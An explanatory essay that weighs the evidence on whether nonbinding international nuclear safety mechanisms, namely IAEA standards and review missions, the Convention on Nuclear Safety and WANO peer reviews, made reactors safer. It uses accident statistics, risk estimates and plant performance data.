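# Did nonbinding international nuclear safety mechanisms make nuclear power safer? The evidence

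## The mechanisms and what would count as evidence that they work

Nuclear safety is legally a national matter. A reactor runs under a licence from the state where it stands. That state's regulator writes the rules, inspects the plant and can order it to shut down, and the company that holds the licence is responsible for running it safely. Since the 1980s, international mechanisms have developed alongside this national system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes safety standards and sends teams of foreign experts to regulators and plants. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, states report on their nuclear safety and question one another's reports. The companies that run reactors review each other's plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). These mechanisms are all soft, meaning that they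 work through advice, reporting and peer pressure and give no one the power to punish a state or close a plant.

### Why safety stayed national

The first proposals went much further than nonbinding mechanisms. According to Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946 that a single international authority take charge of all development and use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. When governments created the IAEA in 1957, its statute required it to respect the sovereign rights of states and made its safety standards compulsory only for its own operations and for projects it assisted. A 1960 document allowed the agency to send safety inspectors to some facilities, but the agency never carried out an uninvited safety inspection, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" with "safety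 missions".

Governments accepted far more intrusive international checks on nuclear weapons than on reactor safety. IAEA inspectors check under binding agreements that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, because most states saw diversion as a danger to everyone. A reactor accident seemed a domestic problem, and until 1979 few had effects across a border. Washington lists other reasons for the difference. Reactor designs varied so much that a single set of rules was hard to write. Features such as containment buildings could multiply a plant's capital cost, and a state short of electricity might weigh that cost differently from a rich one. The agency worried that it would share the blame if a plant it had checked went wrong. Some critics also feared that states would agree only on weak international rules, which would then undermine strict national ones. This last objection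 has some merit, and it helps explain why some states with large nuclear programmes were wary of international rules.

Two accidents changed the politics of nuclear safety. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and rates its members' plants. The IAEA set up a system for collecting incident reports and, in 1982, a programme of plant reviews. Then in April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material far into Europe. By September the IAEA's members had approved two treaties, one on notifying neighbours of an accident and one on helping after an accident, and 51 countries signed them within hours. A year or two earlier, governments had been willing to accept similar procedures only as guidelines. Demand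 for plant reviews also jumped, from 13 between 1983 and 1986 to ten in 1987 alone.

The operators met in Moscow in May 1989 to found WANO. They modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's main electricity generator, told the meeting that "it is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us", as the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that day.

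None of this moved authority away from states. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, records that a 1991 IAEA conference called for an international approach but also declared that safety should be "primarily enforced at national levels". In the negotiations that followed, countries with few or no reactors mostly wanted compulsory controls run by the IAEA. Regulators and states with large nuclear programmes wanted, and got, a treaty built on incentives. The negotiators accepted weak duties to bring in countries running Soviet-designed reactors that lacked basic safety features. GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's audit office, described the draft as a way to win wide support, above all from those countries.

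### How each mechanism proceeds

The IAEA's safety standards come in three tiers. Safety Fundamentals set out principles, Safety Requirements set out conditions that a state or operator must meet to conform, and Safety Guides explain how to meet them. The standards are public, and a state may copy them into its own law, adapt them or ignore them. Ignoring them has no direct consequences. The standards matter mainly because the IAEA's review teams judge against them. A party to the Convention that departs from them should also expect to explain to other states why its own rules protect people equally well.

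The Convention's parties, of which there were 95 in April 2024, must take part in review meetings on a three-year cycle. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) sets out the procedure. Each party submits a national report seven and a half months before the meeting. The others read it and post written questions up to four months before, and the state posts its answers up to one month before. In Vienna the parties split into country groups, where each state presents its report and takes questions. The group then agrees on a short review that notes good practices, challenges and disagreements, and a rapporteur presents the findings to all the parties. Every party can read the underlying documents on a closed website. The debates are confidential, but the public gets a summary that the parties adopt by consensus. Since the seventh meeting,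 in 2017, the IAEA has also published each national report within 90 days unless the state objects. If a state ignores its peers' comments, they can raise the matter again three years later. A majority can also call an extraordinary meeting. The parties have held two, one to revise the reporting guidelines and one after the Fukushima accident, but neither was held to call a single state to account.

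An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines a country's regulator and the laws behind it. The government requests the mission, usually two or three years ahead and sometimes at the IAEA's suggestion. The regulator first spends several months, often more than nine, assessing itself against IAEA standards and drafting an action plan. Then 12 to 21 experts, most of them regulators from other countries, visit for 9 to 15 days to read documents, interview staff and watch inspectors at work. The team makes recommendations where it finds departures from the standards and suggestions where it sees possible improvements. The report goes to the government, and the IAEA encourages publication but does not require it. Two to four years later, a follow-up mission should check what the state has done, but the state must request that too, so a government that dislikes its report can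 avoid a follow-up. The IAEA counted 149 missions between 2006 and 2024.

Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions review how a plant is run, including work in the control room and the maintenance workshop. According to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, the state requests a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, and the host agrees the scope with the agency. A team of IAEA staff and outside specialists then spends three weeks at the site, with more than half of the review time spent in the field watching people work. The team grades its findings as in an IRRS mission and discusses them with the plant's staff before it leaves. A smaller team usually returns after about 18 months. The final report goes to the national authorities. If the state agrees to release the results, the agency adds them to a database that it shares on request with people in the nuclear industry. Teams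 have occasionally warned that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without improvements, but the decision stayed with the state. By May 2022 the agency had sent 213 missions to 119 plants in 37 countries.

Unlike the other mechanisms, WANO reviews don't involve governments. They began as a voluntary pilot in 1991, and members are now obliged to host them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A team from outside the host company compares the plant with the industry's idea of excellence and reports on strengths and areas for improvement. Since Fukushima, reviews have taken place every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up after two. The plant's chief executive also receives a number ranking the plant's performance, which WANO's then chief executive described to the EPRI Journal (2017) as a way to make members accountable to each other. The number is never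 made public, and WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) confirms that non-members cannot access the database of results. WANO now also collects about 60 indicators from every member unit each quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, so it no longer depends entirely on visits to notice a plant in decline. If a company ignores the advice, its peers will disapprove, but WANO has no licensing power over it.

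Washington sorted these procedures into two forms of peer review. In the first, specialists visit a site, at the host's invitation, to help it apply good practice. In the second, states examine each other's written reports to monitor compliance with a treaty. Delegates in Vienna can read only what a government chose to write, so they may miss a badly kept pump room that on-site reviewers would see. But they can question a state that would never have invited a team. She thought both forms work by creating a group of equals, in which peer pressure and public scrutiny discourage members from falling short.

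Those two pressures can conflict. Confidentiality makes it easier for a regulator to admit a weakness, but it also hides the weakness from voters and journalists. Washington saw that a public database of poor reviews might push plants to act or might stop them from asking for reviews. She also warned that reviewers may go easy on colleagues, out of sympathy or in the hope of being treated leniently themselves. She cited an earlier critic who suspected that some states wanted approval more than advice. She was hopeful on balance, but she wrote two years before the first review meeting, so her view of the Convention was a forecast.

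### In what sense the Convention binds

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is a treaty that places legal duties on the states that join it. Each must have a licensing system, inspections, and a regulator that has adequate powers and staff and is effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Each must also submit reports and attend the meetings. A state that operated reactors without a regulator, or submitted no report, would clearly be in breach.

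Most failures are less clear-cut than that. In the preamble the parties commit themselves to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards, and they call the treaty an "incentive Convention". Many of the duties are to take "appropriate steps". Under Article 6, on old reactors, a party must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If those are not enough, it "should" (not "shall") carry out plans to shut the plant as soon as practically possible, and the timing may take account of energy supply and of social and economic effects. Washington reports that negotiators softened this clause after some states argued that they could not afford to close reactors without compensation. No one has the authority to rule on what "adequate" or "practicable" means. When parties disagree about the treaty, they must consult each other at a meeting under Article 29, and they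 have no court to go to afterwards. The treaty's safety duties are therefore loosely worded and weakly enforced, although its duty to report is fairly strict.

### The chain that the evidence must support

For any of these mechanisms to have made nuclear power safer, five things must have happened in order: a state took part, reviewers found a fault, a rule or practice changed, plants operated differently, and the risk of an accident fell. Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

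| Link | Evidence that reaches it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A state takes part | Treaty membership, mission counts, published reports | Whether the states with the worst problems stay away |
| Reviewers find a fault | Mission reports and their graded findings | Faults that the team missed or that lay outside the agreed scope |
| A rule or practice changes | Follow-up missions, new laws, surveys of regulators | Whether the host would have made the change anyway |
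| Plants operate differently | Performance data, such as the rate of unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns); studies of organizations | Which of several changes made at the time was responsible |
| Accident risk falls | Accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year); engineers' risk estimates | Whether a modest fall in risk lies behind a short run of good luck |

There is plenty of evidence for the first two links and less for the later ones. The IAEA's *40 Years of OSART* reports that operators had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of findings by the follow-up visit. That figure is evidence for the third link, but it cannot show that the findings were important or that the reactors became less likely to melt down. Even at the third link, it is hard to tell how much a mission contributed. An IRRS host writes its own action plan before the foreign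 team arrives, so a recommendation may repeat something the regulator already meant to do. The regulator may well have examined itself more thoroughly because a visit was scheduled, but a mission report alone cannot establish that.

The chain also leaves out what reviewers learn. A reviewer who spends three weeks at another plant may go home with a better way of training operators, and this won't appear in any report on the host plant. Such learning could be a large part of the benefit. It is very hard to check, but claims about it still need evidence.

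Three ideas help in judging the evidence, and a simple example illustrates them. Suppose a town offers drivers a free refresher course, and the drivers who take it have fewer crashes the following year than those who don't. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same drivers without the course. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar drivers who didn't take the course. A *selection effect* is a misleading difference that arises because people who accept an offer already differed from those who did not. In this case, careful drivers may be more likely to sign up. *Confounding* is the mixing of one cause's effect with that of another that arrived at the same time. If the town also put up speed cameras that year, crashes among the course-takers would have fallen even if the course taught them nothing.

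Nuclear reviews suffer from both problems. States volunteer for IAEA missions, and a regulator confident enough to invite foreign critics may already be a good one. The bias can also run the other way, since governments sometimes invite reviewers because they know they have a problem. Washington notes that Eastern European states in the 1990s cooperated with international bodies partly because they needed money to fix their reactors. Those plants would look worse than plants that never had a visit, however useful the advice was. The money is also a confounder, because if a plant received both foreign advice and foreign equipment, we can't tell which helped. The accidents that led to the international arrangements also frightened governments and companies into making their own reforms.

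WANO reviews nearly every operating plant, which largely removes the concern about volunteer bias but leaves almost no unreviewed plants for comparison. Researchers therefore have to look at the timing and details of changes at reviewed plants. The evidence would be persuasive if the reviewers were the first to raise a fault, the plant had no plan to fix it, no national reform was already under way, and the plant soon changed the part of its operation that the reviewers had criticized.

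## Why the record of severe accidents cannot settle the question

The last link in the chain, a fall in accident risk, is hard to check by counting meltdowns before and after the international mechanisms appeared, because there have been so few. By the end of 2024 the world's power reactors had run for 20,163 reactor-years, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). On the usual count they had three severe accidents in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years.

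### How little a quiet decade tells us

At the end of 2024 the IAEA counted 440 reactors, 417 operating and 23 in suspended operation. In ten years, that many reactors accumulate 4,400 reactor-years. If the true risk is one severe accident per 5,000 reactor-years, we should expect 4,400 ÷ 5,000 = 0.88 severe accidents in that time. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of ten years without a severe accident is then e^−0.88, or 41 per cent.

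If foreign reviews and treaty meetings cut the risk in half, which would be an enormous success, the expected number of accidents in a decade would fall to 0.44, and the chance of having none would rise to 64 per cent. (Counting only the 417 operating reactors, the chance would rise from 43 to 66 per cent.) A decade without an accident is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the mechanisms halved the risk as if they did nothing.

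Waiting longer helps, but slowly. A fleet of 440 reactors would have to run for 34 years without a severe accident before the chance of such a record at the old accident rate fell below 5 per cent. By then most of the reactors, regulators and rules would have changed for other reasons.

### Before and after Chernobyl

Most of the international arrangements date from after Chernobyl, so it seems natural to divide the record there. Operators had accumulated roughly 4,000 reactor-years by April 1986 and have added about 16,000 since. Two of the three accidents happened in the first period and one in the second. Taken at face value, the accident rate fell eightfold, from one per 2,000 reactor-years to one per 16,000.

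Luck could easily have put two of the three accidents in the first period. If the accident rate never changed, each accident had a 19.8 per cent chance of falling in that period, which holds 4,000 of the 20,163 reactor-years. The chance that two or more of the three fell there is 3 × 0.198² × 0.802 + 0.198³, or about 10 per cent. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they call a difference significant. The 4,000 is approximate, but using 3,500 or 4,500 instead gives 8 or 13 per cent. If Fukushima counts as three accidents, because three cores melted, the early period has two out of five and the chance rises to 26 per cent.

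In that last figure, the three Fukushima meltdowns count as independent events, which they weren't. Reactors on one site share a coastline, an operator and often power lines, so whatever disables one may disable its neighbours. Three meltdowns at one plant are therefore little better than one as evidence of how often such disasters start.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. In 2011 the French writers Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within thirty years was a statistical certainty. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) retraces their calculation, which divided four reactor explosions, three of them at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years and multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. This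 gives 1.22 expected accidents, which Dessus and Laponche misread as a probability above 100 per cent. The Poisson formula converts that figure into a probability of about 70 per cent, or 46 per cent if Fukushima is counted once.

The dividing date creates another problem, because INPO and WANO each began work soon after a disaster. An extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If a council puts up a warning sign after three crashes at a junction in one month, an unusually high number, there will probably be fewer crashes the next month even if no driver reads the sign. Similarly, INPO and WANO were both likely to look good for a while whatever they did.

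A rough correction is to leave out Chernobyl, which had to fall at the end of the first period because its date was used to divide the record. If the accident rate never changed, the chance that at least one of the other two accidents came before Chernobyl is 36 per cent. The quarter-century without a severe accident between Chernobyl and Fukushima is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Reactors ran for roughly 10,500 reactor-years in that time, and at the average rate for the whole record they had a 21 per cent chance of having no severe accident.

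### What the statistical studies counted

Researchers can compensate for the small number of disasters by also counting smaller events. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) searched published sources for unintended events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They included mines, fuel factories and transport as well as reactors. They found 174 events between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each by adding up property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for every death. For most of the analysis they kept only events that cost more than $20 million, because the record of cheaper ones is incomplete.

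The number of these events per operating reactor fell from the 1970s onwards. Separate trend lines for the periods before and after Chernobyl fitted the data better than a single line, and the rate dropped noticeably between the two periods. The researchers found no statistically significant further decline after Chernobyl. They estimated the 2014 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year, or about one event a year worldwide.

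Severity changed at a different time, around 1980. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the most expensive events came to dominate the total. Under the curve that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to events since 1980, the chance that an event costs more than *x* million dollars is (20/*x*)^0.55, so about 8 per cent of events would cost more than $2 billion. Because the exponent is below 1, the curve has no finite average, and one accident can outweigh everything else in the record. Fukushima alone made up nearly 60 per cent of the damage in the database. Average losses are therefore useless for measuring progress, since a single accident can cancel out decades of improvement in them.

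Wheatley said in a University of Sussex statement that the team had detected a positive effect of the industry's responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The data show changes around those dates, but without unaffected reactors for comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of an international response from that of a national one. The timing also gives little support to the international mechanisms, because WANO's reviews and the Convention both date from the 1990s, when the rate of costly events was already flat. With about one such event a year, however, a modest decline could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also suggest that part of the fall in median cost came from operators reporting more small events after Three Mile Island.

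The data do little to narrow forecasts of future accidents. The 2015 paper gave a 50 per cent chance of another loss on the scale of Fukushima within 50 years, with "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that *Risk Analysis* published in 2017 changed that period to between 60 and 150 years.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted only core melts, with or without a release of radiation, and treated Fukushima as one event. This narrower definition left ten events between 1959 and 2011. They then ran four models on the same data to see how much Fukushima should change an estimate of the risk.

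| Model | Main assumption | Core melts per reactor-year, data to 2010 | With Fukushima added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Every reactor-year carries the same risk | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Constant rate with a prior | The same, but starting from a US engineering estimate of about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Time trend | Risk changes by a fixed percentage each year | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
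| Weighted average | Recent accidents tell us more than old ones | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 500 |

Fukushima raises the estimated risk by about 8 per cent in the first two models and more than triples it in the time-trend model. In the weighted model the estimate rises about 44-fold, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten. All the models use the same data from before Fukushima, yet their estimates for 2010 differ by a factor of more than sixty.

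Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the weighted model because they think the simpler Poisson models wrongly assume that each year's accidents are independent of the previous year's. Most reactors that run one year also run the next, with the same designs and much the same knowledge, so the years are connected. Their statistical test rejected independence, though they say that counting only accidents with large releases would tend to reverse that result. Their objection to the simpler models is sound, but their preferred estimate is hard to believe. One core melt per 500 reactor-years would mean nearly one a year across the world's fleet, and no power reactor has melted down since 2011. The estimate does fall again with each year without an accident, but an estimate that changes so much after one accident is a poor guide to whether a review programme worked.

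Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they define an accident. Wheatley and colleagues find a plateau after Chernobyl because costly incidents kept happening about once a year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find that risk fell until 2010 because their list has no core melt between 1989 and 2011. They note that a broad definition provides more data but less information about catastrophes, while a definition limited to the worst accidents leaves only Chernobyl and Fukushima.

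The list of core melts is good evidence that the rate fell. Eight of the ten happened by the end of April 1986, in only a fifth of the reactor-years, and the chance of that under a constant rate is below one in a thousand. But five of those eight came before 1970, long before INPO, WANO or IAEA review missions existed. The five include melts at a sodium-cooled experimental reactor in California, a fast breeder in Michigan and gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, whereas most reactors today are cooled by ordinary water. Much of the decline therefore reflects the end of the industry's experimental years. Without the years before 1970, three of the remaining five melts happened by the end of April 1986, and the chance of three or more under a constant rate is about 6 per cent, even before allowing for regression to the mean.

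The IAEA's International Nuclear Event Scale, a shared official measure of severity from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), might have settled some of this, but Wheatley and colleagues could find scores for only 72 of their 174 events. They had scores for 74 per cent of the events in Western Europe and 20 per cent of those in North America, so a comparison between regions would partly reflect differences in how often scores are published.

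### Near misses and calculated risk

We can learn about risk from near misses without waiting for a disaster. Engineers call an event a *precursor* if it completes some, but not all, of the steps towards core damage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and the core partly melted. The US regulator has since screened incident reports for precursors and estimated how likely each was to lead to core damage.

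Precursors are far more common than meltdowns, so a trend shows up sooner. They also bear directly on the purpose of nonbinding mechanisms, which is to carry warnings from one plant to the next. But a count of precursors depends on operators reporting them. If a review team persuades operators to report their mistakes honestly, the count goes up even as the plant gets safer. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable, because reporting rules differ. Estimates of how close an event came to disaster also depend on an engineering model, so any error in the model affects them.

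These models also produce the *core damage frequency*, the calculated chance that a reactor's core will be damaged in a year. Analysts list what could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. They trace which combinations of equipment failure and human error would lead to core damage, assign each combination a probability and add up the probabilities. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque collected the main American figures. The first large study, in 1975, gave about one in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1990 study of five plants averaged about one in 11,000. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute reported one in 50,000 in 2008, after the frequency had fallen steadily since 1992.

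Those dates are consistent with safety improving while INPO was at work, but the figures do not all measure the same thing. The estimate for 1990 is worse than the one for 1975, even though plants had made many changes since Three Mile Island. The two studies covered different reactors and used different methods. A later fall in the estimates may come partly from better equipment and partly from analysts replacing cautious assumptions with more favourable ones.

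The calculated accident rates are also much lower than the historical rate. Ten melts in 14,500 reactor-years is one per 1,450, about 34 times the rate in the 2008 estimate. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) illustrates the gap with a fleet of 400 reactors, for which past events suggest a major accident every 25 years and calculated risks suggest one every 2,500. The gap arises partly because modern American plants are being compared with a world history that includes many early prototypes, and partly because the calculations leave out some causes of accidents. Specialists who defend the method told Wheatley and colleagues that many studies cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, which excludes earthquakes and floods. In their view, the method is sound and analysts should apply it more widely. That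 is a fair defence, but it also means that a low published figure may leave out the kind of event that destroyed Fukushima.

Calculated risk is most useful for judging a review of a single plant. If foreign experts persuade an operator to install another backup generator, engineers can calculate how much it lowers the plant's core damage frequency without waiting for an accident. But many of reviewers' recommendations concern training, management and the regulator's independence, which risk models capture poorly or not at all. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque blame Fukushima partly on a regulator influenced by the companies it oversaw. A review that corrected this might have prevented the accident while barely changing the plant's calculated risk.

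## Plant performance since the 1980s and the rival explanations for it

Severe accidents are too rare to show whether foreign reviews made plants safer, but operators also routinely record scrams, how much of the year each reactor was available, and the total radiation dose their workers receive. These figures are evidence on the fourth link in the chain, whether plants operate differently. Several of them improved a great deal in the 1980s and 1990s, but the cause is harder to identify because operators, regulators, industry reviewers and electricity markets all changed in the same decades.

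### The trends

Scrams changed the most. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) assembled 16 years of operating records from 47 American reactors. Their totals imply about 7.3 unplanned scrams per reactor per year of operation in 1976–1979, 5.6 in 1980–1985 and 2.6 in 1986–1991. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, counted about 50 scrams in fiscal year 2007 in a fleet of about 104, or about one for every two reactors.

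Since then the number of scrams may have stopped falling. An unofficial tally, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 760 from 2011 to 2025, again about 50 a year. But operators triggered roughly 40 per cent of these by hand, and the NRC's figure for 2007 may cover only automatic scrams. If so, automatic scrams have fallen further, to about 30 a year.

WANO has published worldwide performance indicators since 1991, including automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (about a year's running). By 2000 these indicators, along with worker dose, waste volumes and the share of time that plants could run, had improved for several years and were levelling off, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* (2000). Most of the published values were medians, however, which don't change if the worst plant gets worse.

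The later figures are mixed. In the table below, availability is the share of its maximum output that a reactor could supply (IAEA, *Energy Availability Factor Trend*). Unplanned loss is the share of output lost to unplanned outages and power reductions (IAEA, *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor Trend* and, for 2024, IAEA country figures). Dose is the total radiation received by everyone who worked at a plant, divided by the number of reactors (NRC reports).

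| Year | World availability (%) | World unplanned loss (%) | US worker dose per reactor (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | – | 107 |
| 2006 | 82.9 | 4.3 | – |
| 2010 | 81.7 | 5.7 | 83 |
| 2012 | 77.4 | 4.6 | – |
| 2016 | 79.6 | 4.7 | 54 |
| 2024 | 83.8 | 3.2 | 53 |
| 2025 | 84.1 | – | – |

World availability in 2025 was barely higher than in 2006. It dipped in 2012 mainly because Japan had idled its reactors after Fukushima, not because most plants were running worse. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, found that the shutdowns pulled the world's average capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum) down from 77 per cent in 2010 to 72 per cent in 2012. The median reactor stayed at about 84 per cent. Availability recovered partly because idle reactors dropped out of the sample. For example, the IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor* table includes only ten Japanese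 reactors for 2022. States supply these data, and the IAEA has received no operating figures from Ukraine for 2022 to 2024.

American workers' radiation dose halved between 2001 and 2016 and then stopped falling. Worldwide, dose has fallen steadily since the early 1990s, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). But dose can also fall because workers do less work. They receive much of their radiation during refuelling and maintenance, when the reactor is off. The NRC attributed the 14 per cent fall in dose in 2010 to an 11 per cent fall in outage hours. A plant could therefore lower its dose for a while by skipping necessary repairs.

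### What happened to shutdowns after Three Mile Island

The study by David and colleagues is the most careful test of whether American plants changed after the 1979 accident. Simple counts of outages can mislead because a reactor that is already off cannot have one, and because the risk varies with time since the last restart. The risk is usually high in the first days, then steady, then higher again after a long run. It also tends to be greater after a long repair than after a brief stop.

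To allow for this, they estimated the *hazard*, meaning the chance that a reactor still running at a given moment is about to have an unplanned outage. Their model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx),

where *t* is the time since the last restart and h₀(t) is a pattern of risk over time that all the reactors share. The term α takes a separate value for each plant in each of three periods: 1976–1979, 1980–1985 and 1986–1991. The term βx adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. The researchers fitted the model to 5,349 spells of operation. If a spell ended in a planned shutdown, they counted it as a run without a failure up to that point.

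Average risk was 20 per cent lower in the second period than in the first, and 49 per cent lower in the third than in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 54 per cent). Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. After the adjustments, the second drop was about one and a half times as large as the first, whereas the two were roughly equal in the raw counts.

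This timing is the best argument that the reforms after the accident mattered. Plants usually improve quickly when new and more slowly after about ten years, but these plants improved faster as they entered their second decade. The reforms also took years to complete. American plants had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, and their training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of operating plants grew by two-thirds.

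David and colleagues also point out that the plants with the most outages improved most, as we would expect if regulators and reviewers concentrated on them. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, against three of the 15 with the lowest. This argument is weaker than it looks, because improvement is harder to detect at a plant that starts with little risk. The published estimates imply that risk fell by an average of nearly 60 per cent at the riskiest 15 plants (leaving out one that never ran in the last period) and about 40 per cent at the least risky 15.

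Regression to the mean could account for some of that remaining gap. The researchers reject this because plants with few outages did not get worse. But average risk halved, so even if those plants' risk stayed the same, they moved closer to the average, as they would under regression to the mean. Regression to the mean could not have halved the average, so the main result still holds.

### Testing the explanations

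If *operating experience* were the main cause, improvement should slow as plants age, and countries with long experience should do best. American outages did not follow that pattern in the 1980s, which counts against the idea that each plant learned only from its own experience. The evidence better supports learning across a whole industry. Kan's *Global patterns and drivers of unplanned nuclear reactor outages* covers 541 reactors in 33 countries from 2003 to 2023. The average reactor lost about 344 hours a year, or two weeks, to unplanned outages. Reactors did better in countries with more accumulated experience and continuous construction, and they improved in their early years. But experience isn't enough. The IAEA figures for 2022–2024 put availability at 93 per cent in the United States but only 63 per cent in France, which has 56 reactors and decades of practice. The United Arab Emirates,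 which had only two reactors in commercial operation in 2022, averaged 88 per cent.

The effects of *national regulation* and *industry review* are almost impossible to separate in the American case because every plant was subject to both. In the year after Three Mile Island, the NRC introduced an action plan on control rooms and training and inspected plants more often. By the end of 1980, every company that ran or was building a reactor had joined INPO. Both bodies made fewer scrams an explicit goal, so under either explanation scrams should have fallen at most American plants from the early 1980s, as they did.

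The NRC attributes much of the improvement to its own regulation. Its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists resident inspectors, faster reporting of serious events and better use of risk estimates among the reasons that plants now run more safely. This explanation is plausible, but the document offers no comparison group to test it. The NRC could also close plants, and in the late 1980s it kept several shut for years because it judged them unsafe. INPO was advising companies that knew the NRC could shut their plants, so its apparent success doesn't show what nonbinding advice achieves without that threat.

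Managers probably mattered too, regardless of who was pressing them. David and colleagues found no significant differences in risk between neighbouring reactors with the same owner at ten of the 11 sites they could compare. These reactors were usually near-twins, which partly explains the similarity. But reactors of similar age, size and make could have very different risks under different owners. In the late 1970s, Brunswick 2 in North Carolina had four times the outage risk of Cooper in Nebraska. Peer review could have done much to narrow such differences, since a badly run plant could copy a better one. But the differences also fit the idea that a good owner would have improved its plants without any outside review.

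*Electricity-market reform* gave owners another reason to run reactors well. Under traditional regulation, a utility could usually recover its costs from customers. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned money only when they produced power. A few large companies bought many of them. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram 2012) compares the change in performance at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time in outages.

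Higher output could have made the plants less safe. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety measures at the sold plants with the change at the others over the same years. She found no deterioration after the sales, and some measures improved. Owners chose which plants to sell, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but this comparison is still much better evidence than a national trend.

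Market reform therefore explains part of the improvement in American output after the late 1990s. It can't explain the fall in scrams from about seven a year to fewer than three, which had happened by 1991. Private ownership doesn't always go with better performance either, since Kan found fewer unplanned outages at state-owned reactors than at private ones. But even before the reforms, and even without reviewers, companies had a good financial reason to prevent unplanned outages. At the 27 plants that improved significantly in the study by David and colleagues, fewer unplanned outages saved about $48 million a year in replacement power.

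*Closure of the worst plants* would raise the average without improving any individual reactor. It does not explain the 49 per cent fall in outage risk, because David and colleagues followed the same plants over time. It could have affected the figures for worker dose, because the NRC drops permanently closed reactors from each year's data, but the effect must be small. The fleet has shrunk by about a dozen reactors since the early 2000s, and for closures alone to have halved the average dose, each of those reactors would have needed a dose about five times the average. Dose also fell within both of the main American designs. According to the NRC, it fell from 175 person-rem in 2002 to 95 in 2024 at boiling-water reactors. The NRC report for 2024 shows a fall from 87 to 32 at pressurized-water reactors over the same period.

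If *international exchange* had a large effect, plants in many countries should have improved after the late 1980s, and those that took part earlier or more fully should have improved sooner. WANO's indicators fit the first prediction, since they improved worldwide in the 1990s. But the series starts in 1991, two years after WANO's founding, so it can't show whether improvement sped up when WANO began work. Exchange had also started earlier through other channels, such as the NEA, which was already compiling scram statistics from its member countries in the late 1980s. American and French specialists also presented papers at an NEA symposium on reducing scrams.

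IAEA plant reviews were too few in the 1980s to have contributed much directly to the early American improvement. Later, when international review expanded, the indicators improved less. IRRS missions began in 2006, and WANO's reviews became more frequent after Fukushima. Unplanned losses worldwide averaged 4.9 per cent in 2005–2010 and 4.2 per cent in 2011–2024, a modest improvement, but the sample changed in those years as Japan's reactors left it. Indicators that are already good also have less room to improve, so the slower improvement doesn't prove that the later reviews were useless.

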